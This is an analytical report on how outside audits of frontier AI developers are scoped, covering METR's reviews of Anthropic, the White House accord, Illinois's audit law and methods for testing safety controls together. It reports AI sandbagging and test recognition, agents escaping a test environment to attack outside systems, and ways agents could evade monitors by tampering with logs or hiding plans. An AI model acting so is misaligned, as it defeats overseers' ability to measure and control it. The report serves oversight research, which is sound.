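Readers could still get the impression that METR reviewed the whole risk report. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that risk is low. The heading doesn't name the section METR reviewed, so "risk" sounds like all the risk the report covers. It is only an entry in a contents list, but people often remember an assessment in about that many words.

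METR had come closer to assessing a whole report when it gave an overall conclusion on Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, along with its disagreements on particular points. But that report covered one kind of risk from one model, so a favourable view of it did not extend to other risks, such as weapons.

The section reviews can also reach quite different kinds of conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, covered the previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 and less capable models automating R&D was very low. METR did not think the risk report adequately supported this claim.

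In its two reviews from that spring, METR accepted one conclusion with reservations and thought another was poorly supported. The second finding concerns the argument, and the risk could still have been very low. In accounting terms, it is closer to the result of missing evidence than to an adverse opinion. There is no obvious way to average the two findings into a grade for Anthropic.

As with Larkfield's separate routes to harm, favourable conclusions on misalignment and automated R&D would put no upper limit on the risk from weapons.

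### Does one section's conclusion depend on another?

The sections of Anthropic's August report also affect one another. To measure whether a model can do dangerous work, an assessor usually gives it tasks and counts the successes. This is good evidence only if the model tries. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, either because people told them to or by their own choice. Anthropic also thought models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed.

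Whether a model would deliberately underperform in tests is a question about alignment. A finding that it can't automate research or help make a weapon therefore depends partly on the section about misalignment. Like the SOC 2 opinion on ANS, the finding is conditional, because it assumes that the model did its best in the tests.

METR's summary on Opus 5.5 makes two claims that depend to different degrees on trusting the model. The first is about how much Opus 5.5 would accelerate R&D in future. METR based its assessment mainly on the model's abilities on long, difficult tasks and did not assess alignment, so it could have underestimated this acceleration if the model had held back. The second claim, about whether AI had already accelerated R&D, is easier to check without trusting the model, because a company's past results show whether its research sped up, whatever the latest model does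 in a test.

In the system card of 22 September, Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 5.5's alignment on its August risk report, which described the risk from misalignment as low. METR had tested Opus 5.5 without assessing alignment, and its review of the report's section on alignment came out four weeks after the release.

Evaluation awareness had already weakened METR's confidence in the spring. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR worried that the model might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. No such evidence exists before a release, or for models that a company uses only internally.

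Security also depends on measuring the pace of research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. So if Anthropic mismeasures the speedup, it may introduce the other controls too late, even if each works perfectly once installed.

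In August, Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Whether this crosses the threshold depends on how one reads it. If the total pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, slightly short of double. But the true figure would be higher if AI had already been helping before October 2025, because the starting pace would then include some of its effect. METR's range for the total, 1.3 to 3 times, allows either answer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

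Faster research also makes every other assessment go out of date sooner. If a developer makes two years of progress in one year, its models advance as much during an eleven-week review as they once did in twenty-two weeks. Rodriguez makes the related point that staff have less time to check that one model is safe before it helps build the next. An assessor who reviewed only the misalignment section might find nothing wrong with a test that takes three months, and might not learn that the company had begun replacing its models every two months.

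### What commercial certificates cover

The assessments a business customer is most likely to see focus much less on catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have SOC 2 reports for their commercial services, which cover matters such as whether outsiders can read a customer's data and whether former employees still have access to a system. These reports can help a hospital decide whether to send patient records to a chatbot, but they don't show whether the model would refuse to help someone attack a hospital. They also need not cover the computers where a developer trains and tests unreleased models, such as the research environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

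Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This certificate is more directly about AI, but it covers a company's system for managing risks, not how well each control works. Larkfield could earn one even if its classifier missed many harmful requests, as long as it had a suitable process for finding and correcting the weakness.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which works on insurance for such agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An assessor combines a review of the assessed company's practices with technical tests of the agent. This gives more evidence about how the agent behaves than a management-system certificate would.

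These assessments usually examine an agent that a business wants to sell or use. Suppose a retailer builds an agent on Larkfield's model to answer customers' questions about refunds. Tests may show that the agent won't reveal other customers' addresses or promise refunds the retailer doesn't offer, but not how Larkfield tested the model before release or whether its next model could escape from the test environment. The retailer's auditor would probably have to treat much of what the tests leave out as Larkfield's responsibility as a supplier.

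In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' institute that writes the SOC 2 rules, introduced a combined offering of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 covers the controls around a system, and AIUC-1 adds the behaviour of an agent within it. If an agent can issue refunds, for example, a customer would want to know both who can change its spending limit and whether a cleverly worded message can make it ignore the limit.

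Pairing two assessments doesn't ensure that anyone checks how the controls affect each other. One assessor could find that only two managers can change the limit on a retailer's AI agent, and another that the agent obeys the limit in 1,000 test conversations. Neither finding shows what happens if the agent has access to a manager's password. Someone would have to investigate that specifically, and the result would be more useful than another certificate for the retailer to publish.

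### The developers' case for targeted assessments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, argued for targeted assessments in a report on outside assessment. One strength of this approach is that a biologist can judge a test of weapons knowledge without understanding how the company secures its computers, and a security specialist can judge that security without knowing biology. A narrow question also makes it easier to say exactly what would count as a bad result.

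METR spent eleven weeks on one broad question at Anthropic, with help from the company's two most knowledgeable researchers on the subject. Its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An assessor who had to cover every control in the same eleven weeks would probably have had to accept more of what the staff said.

Giving assessors wide access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But an assessor that holds unreleased details from several developers is an attractive target, so a company has a legitimate reason to share only what the assessment requires.

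These arguments support doing narrow assessments well, but they are less persuasive as reasons for a developer to choose every question itself. The classifier gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it, and a specialist hired to test a different control would have had no reason to look for it. Even when a developer gives several specialists good access, nobody may be responsible for comparing their assumptions. For example, the biologist may assume that the monitor will catch an attempt to switch off the classifier, while the security specialist assumes that the model would never try.

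### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As part of this, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator who stays for months could notice changes that a review before each release would miss, such as a new training method that makes the monitor less effective.

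METR spent weeks with Anthropic's data and staff for its November report, which appeared less than two months after the company's pledge. McCandlish said that the work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, but he called it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful, because reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why access alone isn't enough. METR had what it called unprecedented access, but Anthropic declined in a few cases to provide information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews followed a predefined scope. An embedded evaluator could face the same limits.

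OpenAI has since made an agreement with Apollo Research that covers both training and monitoring. The agreement still leaves out much of what a broader assessment would need to examine, including how well OpenAI's classifiers stop customers from misusing its models.

The pledges would be more useful if evaluators could follow a problem from one control to another without negotiating a new contract. Suppose Larkfield's evaluator is examining the monitor and notices that its alarms go to a contractor who never answers them. If the agreement is limited to the monitor, the evaluator might have to report that it produces alarms correctly and leave out the contractor. A better agreement would let the evaluator ask to see the contractor's records and tell readers if Larkfield refused.

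## What do laws and agreements require audits of AI developers to cover?

A developer and its evaluator can agree on a narrow contract partly because hardly any rules specify what an audit must include. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House and an Illinois law that requires annual audits from 2028 now set some terms in the United States. The important questions about each are what the auditor gives an opinion on, who sets the scope, whether a company may leave controls out without telling readers, and whether anyone must judge the controls together.

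### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways
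- have an internal team ensure that "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection" are operating as intended, and that someone fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended"
- designate an independent committee of the board to oversee this work, receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

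The auditor's opinion would therefore be about the controls, not about how safe they make the company. The phrase "as intended" also means that the auditor would judge the controls against the company's intentions. If Larkfield never meant its monitor to check web pages, a monitor that doesn't check them is operating as intended, and an auditor who kept to the accord's wording would have no grounds to object. In accounting terms, the accord covers the operation of controls but not their design.

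The word "all" appears in the description of the internal team's task but not the auditor's. The difference may be unintentional, since "the controls" most naturally means those in the first layer, which would include Larkfield's isolated test environment. But a company that wanted to show its auditor only two controls could argue that the text allows it. The text also doesn't require the company to tell anyone about the others.

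The National Law Review lists other matters the accord leaves open, including auditors' qualifications, independence standards, testing methods and whether the public will see the results. In practice, each company can settle these with the auditor it hires and pays. The board committee is the only body that would see reports from every layer, so it could compare them and ask how the controls affect one another. The accord does not require it to do so, or specify what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

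Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that it carries no legal weight. It suggests only that companies "should" adopt the four layers. In the firmer closing lines, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, the signatories wrote that their companies are committed to these controls and audits whether or not a law requires them, and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

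### The deadlines of 3 December

The White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, its members met the companies and announced the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement that CNA quotes. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

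The controls themselves have no deadline beyond those minimum standards. By the end of December the companies must announce only "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls that monitor their models' alignment, according to the passage quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the passage at more length than CNA does.

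Oddly, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for its controls, and perhaps well before some of the controls exist. An auditor can't give an opinion without suitable criteria. One who starts in December could test controls already running against the company's own benchmarks, or help the company prepare for a later audit, but helping to build the controls would make it harder to judge them independently afterwards. The White House gave no date for a first audit report.

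The meaning of "minimum internal standards" is also unclear. All six companies could share one set of standards, or each could write its own, in which case Larkfield's 60 per cent threshold for its classifier might qualify. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body could produce common criteria, but probably not in time for the January deadline.

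The December statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the accord. An auditor who "monitors model safety" might test models without examining any controls, whereas the accord is about whether the controls work. The statement sets dates for carrying out the accord and mentions no amendment to it, so the accord's text is the better guide. A company that preferred model testing could still cite the statement's later wording.

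### The first appointments

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, before any deadline existed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said these efforts "also support" its commitments under the accord. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so the four organisations may well qualify, although none is an accounting firm.

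| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of models after training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

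Apollo's terms are more demanding than anything in the accord. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine training and monitoring, and assess whether models try to subvert safeguards under strong tests and whether they have tried to during internal use. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo will publish its limitations, "including questions we couldn't assess". That amounts to an exclusion statement, which the accord doesn't require. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

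Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Apollo's assessment connects training with monitoring, so it partly judges safeguards together. But none of the four announced tasks combines the results of the other three. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but argues that they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

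### What an Illinois auditor must examine

Illinois went further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act requires audits of large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, such a developer must hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

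Law firms have described that duty in different ways. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors "examining model risks and mitigations". The statute is narrower than either description because "this Section" refers to Section 10, which deals mainly with the developer's safety framework and its public reports on new models. Wilson Sonsini comes closest, describing an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements.

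Section 15 gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. If Larkfield took three weeks to report one, it would break the law but not the section that the auditor has to check. The auditor might still come across the delay, because Larkfield's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to such incidents.

Under Section 10, a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds it uses for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The legislature chose the subjects, so Larkfield couldn't remove any of them from the audit, but Larkfield decides what to promise under each. For internal use, it could write two pages about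 its monitor and one vague sentence about the isolated test environment, which would leave the auditor little to check about the test environment.

The framework must also address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it, so some interaction failures would fall outside the framework.

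### "Substantially complied"

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied" with Section 10. If there were material deviations, the report must identify and explain them, and include any recommendations for improving how the developer ensures compliance. The act does not define "substantially". An accountant would probably treat it much like "in all material respects", but one auditor might excuse a skipped test that another considers material. The act also does not specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance.

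Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as planning, evidence and professional judgement, including what to do when a client withholds records, but they contain no criteria for a good classifier. Requiring auditors to follow existing standards may therefore make the audits more careful without making them more consistent with one another.

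A separate clause calls for "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including whether the developer has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible. On a narrow reading, which Skadden adopts, these are the controls that keep the company in compliance, such as a manager who signs off each model's report. On a broad reading, they also include the classifier and the monitor, since the developer uses them to carry out its framework. The clause makes no exception for controls the developer wants to leave out, so on the broad reading Larkfield's two-control audit would not satisfy it. Even then, the auditor would have to assess the controls in detail but would not have to conclude that they are effective or consider how they depend on one another.

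### Access and publication

The Illinois act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff, which Chiodo considered the most important kind of access. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

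Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy on its website with a short summary of the findings. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the developer also provides the audit report to the state. The statute doesn't require the developer to send the state more than the redacted copy, so officials may at first see no more than the public does.

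The report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. A careful reader could use this to work out what the auditor did not examine, but the act does not require the report to list those omissions. Readers may get more protection from another provision, which bars a developer from making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. If Larkfield announced "Independent audit confirms Larkfield is safe" after an audit of its compliance with its framework, it could be breaking the law.

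### California and the European Union

Illinois was the only state to require such audits when it passed its law, according to Skadden. California's legislators have considered two related bills. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The private body, rather than the developer, would have set most of the scope under a state-approved plan. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would mostly regulate the auditors. They would have to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but other laws or the contract would determine what each audit covers.

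The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Its safety chapter requires signatories with the most capable models to have qualified independent evaluators test them for serious risks. A company can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code also requires the company to judge whether each risk is acceptable on its own and whether the overall risk is acceptable. This comes closer to requiring an overall judgement than the accord or the Illinois act does, but the company makes that judgement, and the outside evaluator need not check it.

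| | White House accord | Illinois act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the outside opinion | Whether controls operate as the company intends | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework, plus its internal controls | The risks of a particular model |
| Who sets the scope | The company and its auditor | The legislature, but the developer writes the framework | The code, with details left to the company and evaluator |
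| Leaving parts out | Not ruled out, and no duty to tell readers | Not allowed for any part of Section 10, but the framework can be thin on a control | Allowed on two grounds |
| Judging controls together | Not required | Not expressly required | The company must judge overall risk |

### Following a framework and keeping risk low

Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to test the classifier every month and the monitor every six months, and to release a model only after a committee reviews both sets of results. Larkfield keeps all these promises. In September it releases a model that refuses fewer requests presented as fiction, a kind the classifier also tends to miss. In the same month it cuts the night team that answers the monitor's alarms. The classifier and the monitor still meet the framework's thresholds in their next tests, because neither test involves the model's refusals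 or the night team. The Illinois auditor can correctly report that Larkfield substantially complied, although its controls now protect the public less well than they did in August.

A reader can infer low risk from compliance only if the framework requires enough of each control and the controls that meet it are enough in combination. An auditor of compliance doesn't have to examine either condition, and PwC's assessment of Facebook showed how little a favourable result can mean when the company has written much of the benchmark. Even the auditor's recommendations under the Illinois act concern "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", not the thresholds themselves.

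The two findings can also differ in the other direction. If Larkfield promised to test the classifier every week but did so every ten days, the auditor might report a material deviation that hardly affected anyone's safety. The Illinois General Assembly set civil penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first failure to comply with its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Larkfield to promise less. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue, so the embarrassment of a published deviation may be the stronger incentive. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

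There is still a reasonable case for auditing compliance. An auditor can check from records whether a monthly test took place, whereas two competent experts may disagree about whether Larkfield's overall risk is low. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may also stay relevant longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. A compliance audit would catch a developer that publishes an impressive framework but doesn't follow it.

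A developer could close part of the gap itself. The Illinois framework must describe how the developer reviews "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Larkfield could, but would not have to, commit there to testing the refusal training, the classifier and the monitor against the same attempts before each release, and to setting a limit on how many attempts could get past all three. The auditor would then have to check that Larkfield had done both.

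## How can interactions among controls be brought into the scope of an audit?

Neither the White House accord nor the Illinois act expressly requires an auditor to judge a developer's controls together, so an audit will cover interactions only if someone writes them into its scope. Other industries do this in several ways. The simplest methods change which systems the auditor examines, and the most ambitious require an opinion on a whole product or organisation.

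### Including whatever could affect a protected asset

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets security rules for shops, banks and other companies that handle payment cards. An assessment covers the people, processes and computers that store, process or transmit card data, along with any others that could affect the security of that data. A server that checks employees' passwords is in scope even if it never holds a card number, because an attacker who controls it could log in to a computer that does.

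A company can leave a system out of scope only if it has isolated the system so well that an attacker who took it over couldn't affect the card data. The company must test that isolation at least once a year. It must also confirm the scope of its assessment at least that often and after any significant change. The company therefore has to justify leaving a system out, whereas in Larkfield's audit a system is out of scope unless the contract includes it.

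To list what to examine under this rule, an auditor needs a named asset to protect and a map of everything connected to it. If Larkfield named the operation of its classifier and monitor as the asset, most of the excluded items would come back into scope.

| Left out of Larkfield's contract | How it could affect the classifier or the monitor | In scope under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who changes the classifier's settings | Someone could switch off the blocking without approval | Yes |
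| Computer that stores the agents' log | The monitor can't check actions missing from the log | Yes |
| Staff who answer alarms | Nobody acts on what the monitor finds | Yes |
| The model's training, including refusal training | The model could learn to leave its plans out of its written reasoning | Yes |
| Isolated test environment | Agents could reach the monitor through a shared service | Yes, unless Larkfield shows that the isolation works |
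| Payroll system on a separate network | It couldn't | No |

The rule puts a system in scope only if it can affect the asset that the company has named. If Larkfield isolated the test environment perfectly from the public product, the test environment would therefore fall out of scope, even though a model inside it might still reach the internet by another route and attack a hospital. To keep the test environment in scope, Larkfield would have to name a broader asset, such as the safety of anyone its models could harm.

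The obvious objection to including interactions in an audit is cost, because nearly all of a software company's systems are connected. The usual reply is that a company can shrink the audit by isolating systems from one another, which also makes them safer. Isolation works less well for training, because Larkfield can't isolate a monitor from the behavior of the model it watches.

The rule also depends on someone testing the isolation properly. In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, which had passed an assessment under the standard that September. They got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, a route the scope rule should have covered. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee wrote in 2014 that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems.

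Even with a complete list, an auditor could examine the five relevant items in the table one at a time and not study how they interact.

### Giving someone the job of checking assumptions

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, includes a method for parts designed before their final use is known, such as a steering chip that no carmaker has ordered yet. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, for instance that another component will cut the motor's power within a tenth of a second of a fault signal. The carmaker must then check these assumptions against the actual car. If cutting the power takes half a second, the carmaker has to change the car, have the supplier change the chip, or show that the difference is harmless.

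A SOC 2 report shows ANS's customers which controls the auditor assumed, but nobody has to report back that the assumptions held. Larkfield's auditor could attach a list of assumptions to the opinion on the monitor and name who must check each one. The infrastructure team might measure every day whether the log reaches the monitor within two seconds. The auditor might set off alarms at three in the morning to see whether an engineer answers within ten minutes. Readers would then get the opinion along with a record of which assumptions had held, and when.

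This form of assume-guarantee reasoning fails if nobody notices and records an assumption. It can also fail if people record an assumption but check it badly. Boeing stated its assumption that pilots would respond in time to an unwanted activation of MCAS, but tested it in a simulator without the other alerts that could accompany one.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, go further with composed evaluation, which starts with two products that have each passed an evaluation, such as an operating system and a database that runs on it. An evaluator compares what the database needs from the operating system with what the operating system's evaluation covered. If the database relies on a function that nobody examined, the evaluator needs more evidence about that function. The evaluator then tests the two products together and looks for weaknesses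 that appear only in the combination.

Composed evaluation partly answers the objection about secrecy. The maker of the operating system doesn't have to reveal its full design to the second evaluator, who works mainly from the interfaces and the results of the first evaluation. But readers can have less confidence in the result. Even the highest of the three composed levels covers only attackers with "enhanced-basic" ability, the second-lowest grade, whereas a single product can be certified against much stronger attackers.

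Larkfield could treat the log as the underlying product and the monitor as the one that depends on it. Its auditor would then have to test the monitor while an agent tampers with the log. The certificate would apply only to the versions tested, so Larkfield would need a new evaluation, or at least a review of the changes, whenever it replaced the model behind the monitor. The method is manageable for a pair of controls but becomes laborious when a monitor depends on a log, a training process, a cloud supplier and a night shift.

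### Starting from the harm

An auditor who starts with a list of controls may never ask about something that isn't on it. Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the harm instead. Larkfield's auditor could apply its four steps to the isolated test environment as follows.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to those losses. The loss here might be damage to another company's computers, and the dangerous state is that a model under test can send data to the internet.

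The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. At Larkfield, the test team starts each test, the infrastructure team decides what the test computers can connect to, and an on-call engineer receives alarms and can halt a test. The diagram also includes the service agents download software from, although nobody at Larkfield thinks of it as a safety control.

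In the third step, analysts take each instruction in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard answers, shown here for the instruction to halt a test:

- The engineer doesn't give it when needed, and agents that are probing the download service carry on.
- The engineer gives it and causes harm, because halting the test also erases the records of what got out.
- The engineer gives it too late, after the agents have reached the internet.
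- The halt ends too soon, and testing resumes before anyone has found every way out.

In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen. A sensible engineer might let the test continue because the test team had warned that the agents would try to hack things, so the alarm looked like a sign that the test was working. Or the engineer might see the agents' transcripts but not the network traffic. In the first scenario, an auditor who checked the alarm, the test team and the engineer each against its specification would find nothing wrong, because the alarm works, the team has told the truth and the engineer has followed the instructions.

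The result is a set of requirements and questions. For example, the engineer should be able to halt a test without the test team's permission, and someone should define in advance which hacking is part of the test. The last of the four unsafe actions resembles what happened at OpenAI, where tests resumed on 7 July and agents found a new way out the next day.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities or show that any control works. Two teams of analysts may draw different diagrams, and a connection missing from the diagram will probably be missing from the results. So it is best used to plan an audit, much as a financial auditor starts with what could go wrong in the accounts and then picks controls to test.

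A shortage of AI auditors matters less here than elsewhere, because someone trained in hazard analysis can lead the work and Larkfield's own engineers can supply much of the knowledge. But the analyst has to be able to interview those engineers, since an engineer's reasons for ignoring an alarm are seldom written down.

### Testing all the controls at once

Running the controls together gives the most direct evidence about how they perform in combination. The auditor sets up the model, classifier and monitor as in the real product, with the usual staff on duty, then submits harmful attempts and counts how many succeed. This method needs a complete system and a representative set of attempts, and it produces one number for the whole combination.

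If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n attempts without a success is 3/n. Supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, and a limit of one in a million takes 3 million. If one attempt succeeds, the auditor needs 473 attempts, instead of 299, to support a limit of 1 per cent.

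Testing the controls together requires no assumption about how their misses overlap. When the auditor tested three controls separately, with 1,000 attempts each, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. If the auditor had sent the same 3,000 attempts through all three controls at once and none had succeeded, the upper limit on the joint miss rate would have been 0.1 per cent.

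The calculation assumes that the attempts are a random sample of what the system will face, which is less likely to be true when attackers choose what to send. If only 30 of the 300 attempts used a clever disguise, the test supports a limit of about 9.5 per cent for disguised attempts, not 1 per cent. At a 9.5 per cent success rate, someone who sent ten disguised requests would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the requests were independent. The test sets no limit for methods of attack that it did not include.

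An auditor can partly make up for this by paying skilled people to look for a way through the controls and reporting how hard they tried. Readers may learn more about attackers from "three specialists failed in 200 hours" than from another thousand routine attempts, although it is not a failure rate. OpenAI tests its research systems in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Those results may not hold for the next, stronger model.

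Rapid change is a serious objection, because the count strictly applies only to the version tested. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, Larkfield would need to make about 27 attempts a day to complete 3,000 for each release, which is easy if software can send the attempts and judge the results.

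Staff are harder to include. Larkfield could not practically wake its engineers 3,000 times, but it could run most attempts automatically and add 20 surprise drills. If the engineers responded properly in all 20, the auditor could put the upper limit on their failure rate at about 14 per cent. That figure would probably be the weakest part of the result, so Larkfield might do better to have the monitor halt agents without waiting for an engineer.

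Such tests cost little compared with what developers already spend on the controls themselves. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it monitors, and the company's tighter security has caused significant costs and delays to research. A company that spends this much on controls has good reason to find out whether they work together.

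### Which combinations are worth testing?

A test of the whole system may show that attempts get through but not which interaction is responsible. To find out, an auditor can switch controls off in different combinations. Ten controls make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Twenty controls make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so nobody can test every combination.

Research on ordinary software suggests that auditors may not need to test every combination of controls. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined how many factors, such as settings or inputs, had to coincide before a fault caused a failure. A browser that crashes whenever it prints has a one-factor fault, and one that crashes only when it prints a page with large type has a two-factor fault. The table shows what share of failures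 in four kinds of software needed at most one factor, at most two, and so on.

| Factors needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testers can cover every combination of a few settings with relatively few tests, because each test includes many such combinations. For ten settings that can each be on or off, six well-chosen tests cover every on/off combination of every pair. Covering every combination of every three settings takes about a dozen.

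Larkfield couldn't use those six tests directly, since about half of its controls would be off in each one. If an attack succeeded with five controls off, nobody would know which pair of missing controls mattered. Larkfield could instead turn off each pair in its own round, which would take 45 rounds, or 13,500 attempts at 300 a round. It should also compare these with rounds that have every control on, in case one control interferes with another, for example by overloading the log.

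For safety controls at AI developers, the percentages may be a fair guide to accidental faults in the ordinary software around a model, such as a log that stops when someone changes a network setting. But they are a poor guide to attacks, because attackers search for rare combinations that normal users would almost never hit. The four products also behaved much more predictably than a large AI model, which can respond differently to the same request.

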